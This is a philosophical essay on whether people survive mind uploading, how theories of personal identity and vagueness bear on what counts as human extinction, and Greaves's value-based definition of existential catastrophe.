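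One reply is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to him. Dave continues as BioDave when there is a BioDave, and otherwise as DigiDave. This reply fails when two candidates are equally closely related to him. Suppose the scan destroys the father's brain and the clinic starts two identical uploads, Left and Right. A simple psychological theory implies that he is whoever is psychologically continuous with him, so he is both Left and Right. Left and Right must then be the same person, but they run on different machines and soon have different thoughts. The father cannot be only one of them either, since neither has the better claim.

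Parfit's own theory of identity avoids the contradiction by adding the condition that a person survives only if the continuity does not branch. If there are two uploads, the father is neither of them. Strangely, this means that if Left is already running and a technician in another country starts Right by mistake, the father has not survived. Without the mistake he would have, even though Left is the same either way. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He took the absurdity as evidence that identity is the wrong thing to care about, since everything worth wanting in the relation between the father and Left is there whether or not Right exists.

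The philosopher David Lewis tried to save the importance of identity by counting people differently. On his theory, a person is a series of temporary stages, so two people were present all along, sharing their stages until the scan separated them, and both survive. Weir relays Parfit's reply, which supposes that someone later destroys Right's computer. The person who included Right's stages has then died, although Left is still continuous with everything that person was before the scan. Before the scan, that person could want someone continuous with him to live on, and could also want to live on himself. Only the first wish would come true, and Lewis conceded that only the first is reasonable in such cases.

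Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks the trouble comes from treating a mind as a particular thing. He argues that uploading could work only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, which can exist in many copies at once. This would make sense of Left and Right, but it would mean giving up the leading theories of personal identity, which all assume that minds are particulars. It would also make murder hard to understand. If a person is like a novel, deleting one of her hundred copies would not destroy her, just as burning one paperback does not destroy *Middlemarch*.

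### Weir's dilemma for transhumanists

Transhumanists usually recommend uploading to people alive now as a way to avoid dying. Weir argues that the recommendation depends on two incompatible views of what a person is. His argument has four premises:

1. The reason for wanting to become posthuman is that one will personally live longer and better, which assumes that people have strong reasons to care about their own future existence.
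2. People have such reasons only if identity is a further fact, and not if it consists of continuities.
3. The reason for thinking that people can survive uploading is that it preserves their psychological patterns, which assumes that identity consists of continuities.
4. Identity cannot both be a further fact and consist of continuities.

So the usual case for uploading is incoherent, because its two halves cannot both be right.

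Weir has good evidence that premises 1 and 3 accurately describe transhumanist writing. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", the reader's "Possible Future Self" describes how marvellous its life is, and the *Transhumanist FAQ* cites the view that people survive if certain information patterns do. A transhumanist could give up premise 3 and rely on Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading, which is compatible with a further fact about identity. But then nobody could check whether the person had survived. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will find out which procedures preserve identity. Weir replies that computing power doesn't help without data, and that nobody has data on the movements of souls.

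Premise 2 is Parfit's, and the argument depends mostly on it. One argument for it concerns a patient who has half her brain replaced. If identity consists of continuities, whether she survives depends on how much continuity we decide to require. That decision is partly arbitrary, so nothing important should depend on it. The other argument is the case of Left and Right, in which identity is lost but nothing else seems to be.

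Ernest Sosa replies that people who learn that identity is unbranched continuity should start to value unbranched continuity, not care less about identity. Similarly, someone who loves cubes and learns that they are six-sided solids with square faces should start to value such solids, not lose interest in cubes. Weir instead compares the discovery to learning that amethyst is just violet quartz. Someone who had treasured amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness could reasonably value it less.

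Weir's comparison works if ordinary concern for oneself depends on believing in something as deep as a soul. I am not sure that it does, since many people who have never believed in souls still take care to stay alive. They may think of their own survival as all or nothing, as Weir suspects, but they would not necessarily stop caring about it if they stopped thinking of it that way.

Mark Johnston takes the middle position that identity matters in ordinary life, but that in bizarre cases such as double uploading it is reasonable to extend one's self-concern to both of the resulting people. Weir answers that transhumanists are planning for bizarre cases. But an upload with no duplicate does not split one person into two, and a cautious society could allow each person only one running copy.

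Even if premise 2 is true, it applies to surviving until next Tuesday as much as to surviving an upload. On Parfit's view, a woman with six months to live has no deep reason to care whether *she* exists in ten years, through uploading or any other means. She still has some reason to prefer a future in which someone remembers her life and finishes her work. Weir accepts that one could coherently argue for uploading on this basis, but expects the argument to attract few people. He thinks its supporters should prefer mild changes that keep the continuities strong. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to the promise of personal immortality than to uploading itself.

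### What philosophers and other people think

In 2020 a survey asked professional philosophers whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. Of the 1,016 respondents counted in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 54% accepted or leaned towards death and 27% towards survival, while 19% gave some other answer. These figures leave out those who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. The question did not specify whether the replacement was gradual, so someone with Chalmers's views might have found it hard to answer.

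The result is surprising given the answers on personal identity in general, where 44% of 1,615 respondents favoured a psychological view, 19% a biological view and 15% a further-fact view. Many philosophers who hold psychological views must therefore doubt that people would survive uploading, or have no firm opinion. Opinion was much more evenly divided on a related question about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, with 40% of 1,575 respondents choosing death and 35% survival. Unlike the upload, the duplicate has a living brain, so part of the difference probably comes from doubts about whether machines can be conscious. Asked which groups have some conscious members, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 27% were against.

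Philosophers' theories of personal identity seem to influence their answers. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, those with a psychological view favoured survival over death in the teletransporter by 67% to 22%, while those with a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

Experiments on people without philosophical training have mostly used transplants and duplication rather than computers. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) reviews several. In one, by Finlay and Starmans, a man named Tom has brain damage and receives tissue from a dead donor. Most participants did not agree that his identity had changed when 75% of his brain tissue came from the donor, but most did agree at 100%. This suggests that people think identity can survive a good deal of gradual replacement, at least when the new parts are human.

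In another experiment, by Weaver and Turri, a machine copies a man named Derek and beams the copies to two planets, where one hugs his mother and the other hugs his wife. About 70% of participants answered that Derek hugged both. *Putting your money where your self is* reports studies in which 1,525 participants had to divide money between the two people who resulted when an accident split someone. Most divided it evenly. Protzko et al. (2023) asked whether obligations follow the mind or the body when the two separate. When Jane and Anne exchanged brains, the most common answer was that both of the resulting women could use the gym membership Jane had paid for.

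Some psychologists concluded that ordinary people think one person can be two people at once. If so, the contradiction about Left and Right would trouble few people other than philosophers. But an even division of money is weak evidence for their conclusion, since parents who divide their estate evenly between two daughters don't think the daughters are one person.

De Freitas and Rips tested the conclusion in five experiments. In the first three, participants imagined that someone had duplicated them. They identified with the copy more often if the original had been killed, and the third experiment tested whether they would switch back when the original was revived. When there was some reason to favour one, most did not identify with both. The fourth experiment used two equally good copies. Participants were less willing to count both as the original after considering the implications, such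 as both copies sharing a bedroom with the original's spouse. In the fifth, people reported that they could not imagine being in two places at once. So people ordinarily seem to think of a person as a single individual, and many apply something like the closest-continuer theory without having heard of it.

Factors that have little to do with survival also influence these judgements. *Gauging Personal Identity* describes an experiment based on Phineas Gage, the railway foreman whose friends reportedly found him "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his skull. Some participants read about a man whose character became much worse, and others read about a man whose character improved by the same amount. People are more likely to say that someone is no longer the same person after a change for the worse. Relatives might therefore accept a kinder, cleverer upload as their father more easily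 than a bad-tempered one, even though kindness is no evidence that he survived the scan.

The wording of a thought experiment can affect readers' judgments about survival as much as its content. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* traces this worry to two cases Williams published in 1970. One is presented as a person moving to a new body, and the other as a person staying in his body but losing his memories and character. Readers tend to think the person goes with the mind in the first case and stays with the body in the second, although much the same thing could be happening in both. Similarly, more people would probably agree to uploading if it were described as moving them to a computer than if it were described as recording their brain and incinerating it.

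*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* reports that the public has become more favourable to uploading in recent years, and that more people would upload if their bodies were dying. Participants first explored a website about two fictional uploaded characters, which may have made the idea more appealing. A dying person might also reasonably try uploading without believing that it would work.

### From what I am to what humanity is

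The definitions of existential risk that Bostrom and Ord gave do not mention anyone's personal survival, so Weir's dilemma leaves them untouched. Sauchelli argues that theories about what each of us is nevertheless affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. The argument can be put like this:

1. In discussions of existential risk to humanity, "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same beings.
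2. What kind of thing we are determines which changes we can survive and which other beings could be among us.
3. So people with different theories of what we are should disagree about which events would end humanity.

Sauchelli illustrates the disagreement with a property, H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organisms properly related to it. A species that evolved from ours and still understood our languages and culture would have H. H seems to suit existential risk researchers, because humanity could evolve and still have it. But someone who thinks we are minds, and that minds can run on computers, should not use H to define the victims of an existential catastrophe, because on that view we could lose H without ceasing to exist.

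An animalist who accepts H has the opposite problem. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by replacing everything except their upper brains with artificial parts. They do so, and later grow biological bodies again. Sauchelli thinks the break in biological organisation would be too great for the same organisms to persist, so this animalist has to count this as our extinction. Many existential risk researchers would not, which suggests that they should adopt a psychological view. But on some psychological views an AI could be one of us, so we might not be extinct in a future containing only such AIs. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, because he is not convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness is possible in digital form.

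The weak point is premise 1, or at least the way Sauchelli understands it. He treats "us" as you, me and everyone else added together. But groups do not generally survive or perish with their members. Humanity still exists, for example, even though everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead. So a theory of when I survive is not enough to establish when humanity does.

Sauchelli's argument is stronger as a claim about membership, since humanity continues only if some later beings belong to it. But a theory of what we are is a poor test of membership too. If we are minds, so are intelligent extraterrestrials, but their survival would not be humanity's survival. Something has to connect the later beings with us, such as descent or a shared culture, and the theories of personal identity do not supply that connection. Sauchelli includes a connection of this kind in H, and acknowledges that researchers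 need an account of "us" that includes our descendants and excludes dangerous AI.

He also thinks Finneron-Burns needs to explain why kinship with human bodies *should* matter before it can guide policy. That seems a fair demand on governments, but people do not usually need a further reason to care about their own families.

### Death without extinction and extinction without death

Suppose all eight billion people upload by destructive scanning on a single day, and the uploads are conscious and live well. If the organism or brain view is correct, all eight billion have died, more than ten times as many as any war or plague has killed. But humanity in the broad sense continues, along with its languages, institutions and unfinished work, so this would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

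If a psychological theory of personal identity is correct, and a scan is the right sort of cause to preserve identity, then people who upload have not died. They are the same people in new circumstances. But if everyone uploads, no human organisms remain, so this would be terminal extinction even though nobody died.

Both descriptions fit the same physical events, and humanity in the broad sense survives in both. How many people died depends heavily on which of the disputed theories of personal identity is correct, but whether an existential catastrophe occurred does not. Pointing out that nobody knows whether people would survive uploading is therefore not enough to show that existential risk is incoherent.

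Conversely, on a psychological theory of survival, everyone could die without either the species or humanity in the broad sense going extinct. Sauchelli remarks that if our survival depends on memory, a mass interruption of the processes that sustain memory would belong on the list of existential risks. Suppose a virus permanently erased everyone's memories, plans and character but left them healthy and able to learn. On a psychological theory, eight billion people would have ceased to exist and been replaced by as many new ones in the same bodies. The species would survive, and if the new people managed to feed themselves and learn to read the books in the libraries, they might rebuild most of what their predecessors had. Whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on how well they recovered, not on how many people had died.

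Everyone now alive will probably be dead within about 120 years, and nobody calls that an existential catastrophe, because other people will have taken their places. The concept is therefore not about the survival of particular individuals, though that may still be what most people care about most. On the brain view, a programme that killed everyone and left contented copies would be a moral horror, and someone who looked only for existential catastrophes would miss it. That is a reason to count deaths as well as existential risks when judging such a programme.

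*Humanity and Individuals in Life Extension* claims that preserving individual lives also preserves the human species, since the species exists as long as there are humans. This is true if people stay biologically human and stop ageing, but not if they survive by uploading.

Torres (2020), in *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?*, argued that someone could oppose all procreation and still want humanity to survive, a position Torres called "no-extinction anti-natalism". Anti-natalists think it is wrong to have children. One well-known argument for this is that harm and benefit are asymmetric: sparing a possible child the pains of life is good, while failing to give it the pleasures is not bad, because nobody exists to miss them. If everyone stopped having children, humanity would normally die out within a lifetime or so, but Torres pointed out that it could survive if a final generation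 used technology to live indefinitely.

The position requires people to keep having children until the technology is ready, and Torres considered whether an anti-natalist could justify that. A final generation would also have to want immortality. Of the 1,113 philosophers asked in the 2020 survey whether they would choose it, 45% accepted or leaned towards yes and 41% towards no.

Even people who never aged would have accidents. If each member of the final generation had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, half of them would be dead after about 1,400 years, and a population of eight billion would be down to about one person after some 46,000 years. That is much longer than recorded history but much shorter than the roughly 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* has already existed. With no births, the final generation could last only if its death rate were much lower.

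Backups are the obvious way to lower the risk of accidental death. If a falling rock crushes someone, a clinic starts her most recent copy. But this saves her life only if people can survive being copied. If they cannot, she is dead and the clinic has created a new person who remembers being her. Torres discussed whether such problems of personal identity undermine the anti-natalist half of the position. They could. If people cannot survive being copied, a society that gave up having children because it is wrong to create new people would still create one after every fatal accident.

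## Gradual change with no clear point of loss

In Chalmers's thought experiment, Dave's brain is replaced one hundredth at a time, and no single monthly operation looks like a death. A population can change in the same way over many generations. If humanity changed this way over two centuries, nobody could name the year in which it ended, if it ended at all. An objector can argue that something with no identifiable end has no clear conditions of survival.

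### One small change at a time

The objector's argument has the form of an old puzzle. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that a million grains do not make a heap. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for "heap", and usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. For humanity, it goes like this:

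1. The people alive now are humanity.
2. If a generation is humanity, and the next generation differs from it only slightly, the next generation is humanity too.
3. In some long series of generations, each differs only slightly from the one before.
4. So the last generation in the series is humanity, however little it has in common with us.

The last generation could be the placid grazing animals of the earlier example, or a single mind spread across a planet. The reasoning works equally well in reverse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out about heaps. If the grazing animals are not humanity, and a slight difference between generations never matters, then we are not humanity either.

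A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction*, a forum post about whether human extinction would be bad, argues that if everyone gradually turned into something else, this would be extinction only in the taxonomic sense and "obviously not bad in any particular sense". People already change their bodies with transplants, implants and hormones, and the commenter thinks *Homo sapiens* may have gone extinct long ago in every sense but the genetic one. The commenter sees a violent takeover as different, because the survivors would be our murderers.

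The commenter is right that a slow change can avoid the killing, but it can still end badly. A thousand edits, each harmless by itself, could produce the grazing animals, and people would have lost as much as if a virus had done it overnight. So step 4 is false for some series of edits, and something must be wrong with step 2.

### Parfit and Greta Garbo

Parfit (1984) considered a similar problem about a single person in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a range of possible operations on himself, called the Combined Spectrum. At the near end, surgeons do nothing. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and he wakes up enjoying acting, with some apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life. Further along, they replace more cells, and the patient has more of Garbo's body and character and less of Parfit's. At the far end, they destroy his brain and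 body and build an exact replica of Garbo at the age of thirty out of new matter.

Parfit plainly does not survive at the far end. If there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether he survives, then somewhere along the range a few cells and one small psychological change determine whether he lives or dies. Performing the operations would not reveal where. At some point a patient would wake up believing she was not Parfit, but we have no reason to trust that belief. Parfit found it very hard to believe that such an important boundary could depend on such a small change and be impossible to locate. He concluded that in the central cases, whether the patient is still him is an empty question, much like whether England was still the same nation after 1066.

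Parfit had no objection to drawing a line anyway, but he thought an arbitrary line has no rational or moral significance in itself. If surgeons agree to call the patient "Parfit" up to case 500 and "someone else" from case 501, it would be irrational for Parfit to treat case 500 as ordinary survival and case 501 as death.

The gradual change of humanity differs from the Combined Spectrum in two ways. First, the last generation in a human series still descends from us, whereas Garbo's replica has no connection with Parfit. Someone who thinks that only descent matters can therefore say that humanity survives throughout, though she must then say the same of the grazing animals. Second, only one of Parfit's cases would happen, whereas generations follow each other, so at every step a new group of people could decide to stop.

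Parfit's conclusion still seems to apply. If we knew exactly what some future generation remembered, whom it descended from, and how it lived, there might be nothing left to discover about whether it was humanity.

### Fifty generations

An invented example shows how long the unclear stretch could be. Suppose each generation is scored on its similarity to people alive now, who score 100%. If each generation keeps 98% of its predecessor's score, the *n*th generation after ours scores 0.98 to the power *n*. Suppose also that reasonable people disagree about how much similarity humanity needs to survive, with thresholds ranging from 60% down to 40%.

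Generation 25 scores 60.3% and passes every threshold, so humanity has clearly survived. Generation 26 scores 59.1% and fails the strictest one. Generation 45 scores 40.3% and still passes the most lenient threshold, but generation 46 scores 39.5% and fails them all, so humanity is clearly gone. Generations 26 to 45 are borderline cases, and the last human generation could be any from 25 to 45, depending on the threshold.

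| Generation | Similarity to us | Possible boundaries on which humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 21 of 21 |
| 25 | 60% | 21 of 21 |
| 30 | 55% | 16 of 21 |
| 35 | 49% | 11 of 21 |
| 40 | 45% | 6 of 21 |
| 45 | 40% | 1 of 21 |
| 50 | 36% | 0 of 21 |

With twenty-five years to a generation, the borderline stretch lasts five centuries.

The single score keeps the example simple but hides what each population kept and lost. Two populations could both score 55%, one that kept language, music and family life but gave up bodies, and another that kept bodies but lost speech. The same difficulty arises even with the colour red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness or saturation, we may be unable to say which is redder. There may likewise be no answer to which population is more like us, in which case no single scale can rank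 them.

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes humans as living in "a narrow region in a multidimensional space of possibilities". Sotala lists things people do in cultures all over the world, including cooking, gossip, jokes, mourning and music, and says that individuals may disagree about which are fundamental. Calculating a similarity score requires deciding how much each item counts, which means taking a side in that disagreement.

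A similarity score can also obscure a clear point of loss in a series of changes. Sotala repeats a scenario of Bostrom's in which people hand over their arithmetic to outside programs, then their use of language, then their personal decisions, and cut away the parts of the brain they no longer need until no conscious experience remains. Overall similarity might fall smoothly throughout, even if experience stopped at a definite point. For someone who thinks consciousness is essential, humanity would end at that point, whatever the score.

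The example also assumes that the losses accumulate. A generation could differ from its parents by 2% by moving back towards us. Sotala suspects that competition would keep the change going in one direction, and gives a laboratory case from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman let viral RNA copy itself in a dish that supplied all the raw materials, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. Strands that dropped unneeded material copied themselves faster. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220, an average loss of about 4% per generation. The comparison with human societies is loose, but parents who would rather not edit their children might do so if everyone else's edited children had an advantage.

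### What the theories of vagueness imply

Philosophers disagree about what is true of the middle generations. According to the epistemic theory, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If so, exactly one generation is the last human one, perhaps generation 33, and step 2 of the sorites argument fails there. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, thinks a word's boundary depends on how the whole community uses it. On his view, slightly different habits of speech would have moved the boundary, so someone who names the right generation is right only by luck.

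The theory that "humanity" has a sharp boundary, set by how English speakers use the word, keeps ordinary logic intact, but it makes the boundary a strange thing to care about. If generation 33 is the last human one, a slight difference in how English speakers talked would have made it generation 32 instead, without changing anybody's life. The theory may be correct about the word, but if it is, the change from generation 33 to 34 is no more worth mourning than the change from 32 to 33.

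Supervaluationists treat all twenty-one boundaries as acceptable. On the standard version of their view, a statement is true if it is true on every boundary, false if it is false on every boundary, and otherwise neither. "Generation 20 is humanity" is true, and "generation 30 is humanity" is neither true nor false. "Some generation is the last human one" is also true, because each boundary selects one, but it isn't true of any particular generation. Critics find this odd, but it fits how many people would want to describe a slow decline into grazing animals, with humanity lost along the way but not on any particular date.

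Other philosophers think truth comes in degrees. If we give the twenty-one boundaries equal weight, "generation 30 is humanity" is true to degree 16/21, or about 0.76. Going from one borderline generation to the next lowers the degree by only about 0.05. Each step in the sorites argument therefore looks almost perfectly acceptable, but the small errors add up. A critic can ask where the numbers come from, and whether degrees of humanity could form a single scale when there are so many ways of being unlike us.

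The example oversimplifies by having the borderline cases begin at exactly generation 26. If there is no sharp boundary between humanity and what comes after it, there is probably none between the clear cases and the unclear ones either. This problem arises for all three approaches and greatly complicates the theory of vagueness. It hardly affects the argument here, because all three still reject step 2, or at least deny that it is fully true. None of them implies that generation 50 both is and is not humanity.

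### Why vagueness is not incoherence

A defender of the concept of existential risk can point out that "heap" and "death" are also vague and that people use them without trouble. Most philosophers think the sorites argument contains a mistake, partly because we use vague words successfully all the time. The drastic alternative is to accept the argument and conclude that vague words, including "bald", "old" and "blue" as well as "existential risk", are incoherent or apply to nothing. Parfit mentions a similarly strict view, on which we can refer to a thing only if we have a test that determines, in every conceivable case, whether it still exists. This view implies that there is no such thing as France.

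Some writers leave a threshold vague on purpose, as Greaves does in her formula for how much value a catastrophe must destroy to count as existential. Borderline cases therefore do not show that the concept contradicts itself.

The objector can reply that it matters where the borderline cases are. Most dying people are borderline cases only briefly, and little depends on whether a few grains make a heap. But if people keep changing themselves, the borderline cases may include the futures they have to choose between. A definition of death that gave no answer for most of the patients in a hospital would be of little use there, even if that vagueness were acceptable in ordinary language.

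This is a better objection because it concerns whether the concept can guide action. Its strength depends partly on the period in question. Mogensen notes that we are likely to meet fewer hard cases when we ask about nearer dates. In the example, all the thresholds give the same result for twenty-five generations, or about six centuries.

An outcome can also be borderline even when everything about it is known. People deciding whether to bring about generation 30 might know exactly how its members would live. If Parfit is right, they should ask whether those lives contain what they care about, not whether the word "humanity" applies. Someone who values each human trait to the extent that it survives loses a little of what she values with every generation, with no special loss at generation 26.

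The difficulty is greater for people who think that humanity's survival matters in itself and is all-or-nothing. David Lewis tried to reconcile this attitude, in the case of persons, with Parfit's. He argued that because identity can be indeterminate, caring about identity and caring about psychological connections can amount to the same thing. Robert Williams (2014) re-examines that dispute in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*. If Lewis's approach failed for humanity, people with this attitude would have to make decisions while knowing that nothing settles whether humanity will still exist.

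### Choosing when there is no fact to find out

Robert Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how someone in that position should choose. In his example, a man called Alpha cares only about his own future. He is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether the man who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. A broker offers to take a small sum from Alpha now, perhaps 100 dollars, and pay Omega thousands. If Alpha refuses, he can spend the money on a last party. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

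| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine had a 50% chance of killing Alpha, he could average each row, which gives 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, and he should invest. On the epistemic theory, he can reason in much the same way about an indeterminate case, because there is a hidden fact to be uncertain about. But if there is no such fact, it is unclear what he would be assigning probabilities to.

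In Williams's model, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one acceptable way of drawing the boundary. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse. Alpha should choose between the two arbitrarily, with the odds of each matching the share of acceptable boundaries on which it is best.

Alpha's later choices also have to fit his earlier ones. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the contract. Cancelling is the better choice if Omega is someone else. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he loses half his money for nothing, whoever Omega is. Williams proposes that once Alpha has acted on one answer to whether he is Omega, he must set aside the boundaries under which he should have acted differently.

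Suppose a long-lived council rules on each of the fifty generations in turn, wants to stop before humanity ends, and gives the twenty-one possible boundaries equal weight. If it had to rule on generation 41 with no earlier rulings, the chance that it would accept that generation as human would be 5 in 21, or about 24%. If it has already accepted every generation up to 40, only six boundaries remain, and five of them include generation 41, so the chance rises to 5 in 6, or about 83%. Williams finds the same pattern when people go along a row of colour patches from red to orange and feel strong pressure to call the next patch red because they called the last one red. He is not sure that people's behaviour matches the exact odds. Still, a government that reviewed genetic edits one at a time might well approve a change late in the series that it would have refused at the start.

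*Unpicking Extinction* recommends delaying extinction by default because this keeps other options open. But the philosopher Adam Elga found that Williams's rules can make postponing a decision look irrational. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a few dollars to decide five minutes later, and Alpha expects to choose arbitrarily then. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 56 to him, compared with 100 for investing at once. If he is not Omega, waiting is worth −94, compared with −90 for refusing at once. The rules therefore count waiting as a mistake whether or not he is Omega, even though the broker is offering him free money. Williams agrees that Alpha should wait and considers several repairs, including letting him settle now what he will do later. A council could adopt a plan in the same way, but its successors might not keep to it.

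Most people would be uneasy about settling the future of humanity by an arbitrary choice. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Robert Williams (2017) gives a reason for this unease. Someone who makes an arbitrary judgement could just as easily have made the opposite one, so her method was unreliable even if she now believes she acted rightly. This is especially uncomfortable when the stakes are high. Williams concludes that a moral agent will take a clearly permissible option, if there is one, over one whose permissibility is indeterminate.

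This gives the council a reason to stop at generation 25, provided that stopping is clearly permissible. Bostrom would dispute that stopping is clearly permissible if it meant giving up posthuman lives for good. The advice does not help a council that takes office at generation 35, because staying there is no clearer a case of human survival than anything else it could do next.

The theories of vagueness also disagree about how much a borderline outcome is worth. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird that loves blue things and has to choose between making one clearly blue object and two borderline ones. If it isn't true that borderline objects are blue, and only true cases count, the bird should make the clear one. If blueness comes in degrees and each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the pair counts for 1.2, so the bird should make those, but at 0.4 each the pair counts for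 only 0.8. Generation 35 is humanity to degree 0.52, so by the same arithmetic two centuries of people like them would contain slightly more humanity than one century of people like us. I doubt that anyone who loves humanity would make the trade for that reason, which suggests that such people are not trying to maximise the amount of it.

### Judging the path by whether people could approve it

Mogensen's second standard for who counts as human depends on whether people could ratify the changes that lead to their descendants, not on a similarity score. The descendants may become alien so long as it is "for the right reasons". Generation 50 could then be humanity in one history and not in another, even if its members were exactly alike in both. For example, parents might have agreed to each change after long argument in the first history, while a company might have made the changes secretly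 in the second.

This idea leaves open who has to approve. Suppose each generation judges the next, and accepts any successor that keeps at least 95% of its own score. All fifty transitions pass, since each keeps 98%. But if people alive now would reject any generation that scored below 50%, they would reject every generation from 35 onwards, even though each generation accepted the next. Approval does not carry over from step to step as identity does in Dave's case. I may approve of my children's values, and they may approve of their children's, while I detest my grandchildren's.

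The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate makes to her weight but may care a great deal about the difference a hundred make. A sensible dieter decides how many chocolates to eat in a week. Similarly, people could approve a whole path of changes, not just the next step, which would give the first generation a veto over the fiftieth. But Mogensen says that our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways, and a slave-owning society with such a veto might have used it against abolition. The problem of similarity also returns if people use the veto to reject distant descendants simply for being strange.

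Asking the last generation for its approval is no better. Steve Fuller, a sociologist who writes about transhumanism, argued in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that our main existential risk is what psychologists call adaptive preference formation, rather than annihilation. People come to want the world they think most likely, because wanting it makes them feel secure. Whether a radical change counts as a success then depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, have altered their values enough to see it as one. Fuller adds that those who acquired their values before the change, or did not survive it, need not agree. He generally favours taking such risks, so he is not offering this as a case against change. Still, his argument implies that the last generation's approval is weak evidence, since that generation would probably approve of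 whatever had produced it.

Fuller describes people who adjust to a new world without meaning to. The problem is worse when people can edit their desires directly. In Sotala's essay, someone who finds permanent bliss unappealing has a bad day and changes her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Bliss then seems a little less unappealing, so she makes another small change. She chooses each step freely and is glad of it afterwards, so every change passes the test of approval, but she ends up perfectly satisfied and doing almost nothing. This happens because each change alters the standard she uses to judge the next.

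As a safeguard, a society could leave some members unedited and consult them before each step. But, as with the removal of envy, they might simply fear the unfamiliar. Nobody has both experience of a change and the old standards, unless people can try the change temporarily and then undo it completely. Even then, a woman in permanent bliss would have to want to come back, or have arranged in advance for someone to bring her back regardless of what she then wanted.

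A defender of Mogensen's proposal can emphasize the phrase "for the right reasons". A person who gives up a prejudice after an argument can say what changed her mind, and others can check whether it should have. But if an edit removes the prejudice, there may be nothing to check. One test might therefore be whether generation 50 could persuade us to adopt its values by argument alone. This would rule out Sotala's case, where mood alone causes the change. It would allow the abolition of slavery, because the arguments against slavery were good and slave owners could have followed them. But the test offers little guidance on changes that nobody makes for a reason, such as gaining a new sense or a new kind of pleasure.

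It would also be risky to rely on a long series of arguments that each seemed convincing. Each step in the sorites argument looks acceptable, but the argument concludes that a herd of grazing animals is humanity. Someone who had agreed to forty-nine small changes in her values, each for what seemed a good reason, would still be wise to consider their combined effect before agreeing to the fiftieth.

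## Defining the catastrophe by lost value instead

There are hard cases in which nobody can say whether the species, its capacities, humanity as a cherished thing or the individual person still exists. An event might instead count as an existential catastrophe because of how much value it destroys, whether or not humanity has gone out of existence. Similarly, an insurer can add up the damage from a flood without deciding whether the rebuilt town is the same town.

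### Greaves's formula

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, it is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe. If it is, and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential was not permanent. Defining a catastrophe by lost expected value avoids this problem, because expected value falls sharply as soon as the regime takes power. If something later removes the last hope of escape, that is a second existential catastrophe, since it destroys most of the remaining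 expected value.

Greaves made the idea more precise. She measures the value of humanity's future by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if and only if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

The symbols mean the following:

- V gives a value to each way the history of the world could go.
- p gives the probability of each history, on the evidence available to the person making the judgement.
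- E[V, p] is the expected value of the world on those probabilities.
- p_C gives the probabilities on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and p_X gives the probabilities on the supposition that X happens.
- α is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The left side is the expected loss from C, and the right side is a large fraction of the expected loss from extinction. Both sides are differences, so adding 500 to the value of every history would change neither, and nobody has to decide which possible world has a value of exactly zero.

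Greaves also has to explain what it means to suppose that C happens. In a case she calls Secret Lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and people hope to overthrow it, but advanced AI has made it permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows. Later, everyone finds out. If we treat the discovery as news and revise our probabilities, the future looks far worse, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the takeover was the catastrophe. She therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which changes the probabilities only of things that C would bring about. Finding out about the lock-in does not bring it about, so the discovery causes no loss of value.

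The same distinction applies to uploading. Suppose everyone uploads, and a proof later appears that the kind of computer they run on produces no experience. The proof would be dreadful news, but any catastrophe would have happened earlier, when people uploaded.

The benchmark still refers to humanity, but Greaves needs only one clear case of extinction, not a boundary between extinction and survival. If everybody now alive vanished this afternoon and left no successors, humanity would be extinct on every account in the dispute. She compares the value lost in unclear cases with the value lost in that one, which doesn't require deciding whether the unclear cases count as extinction.

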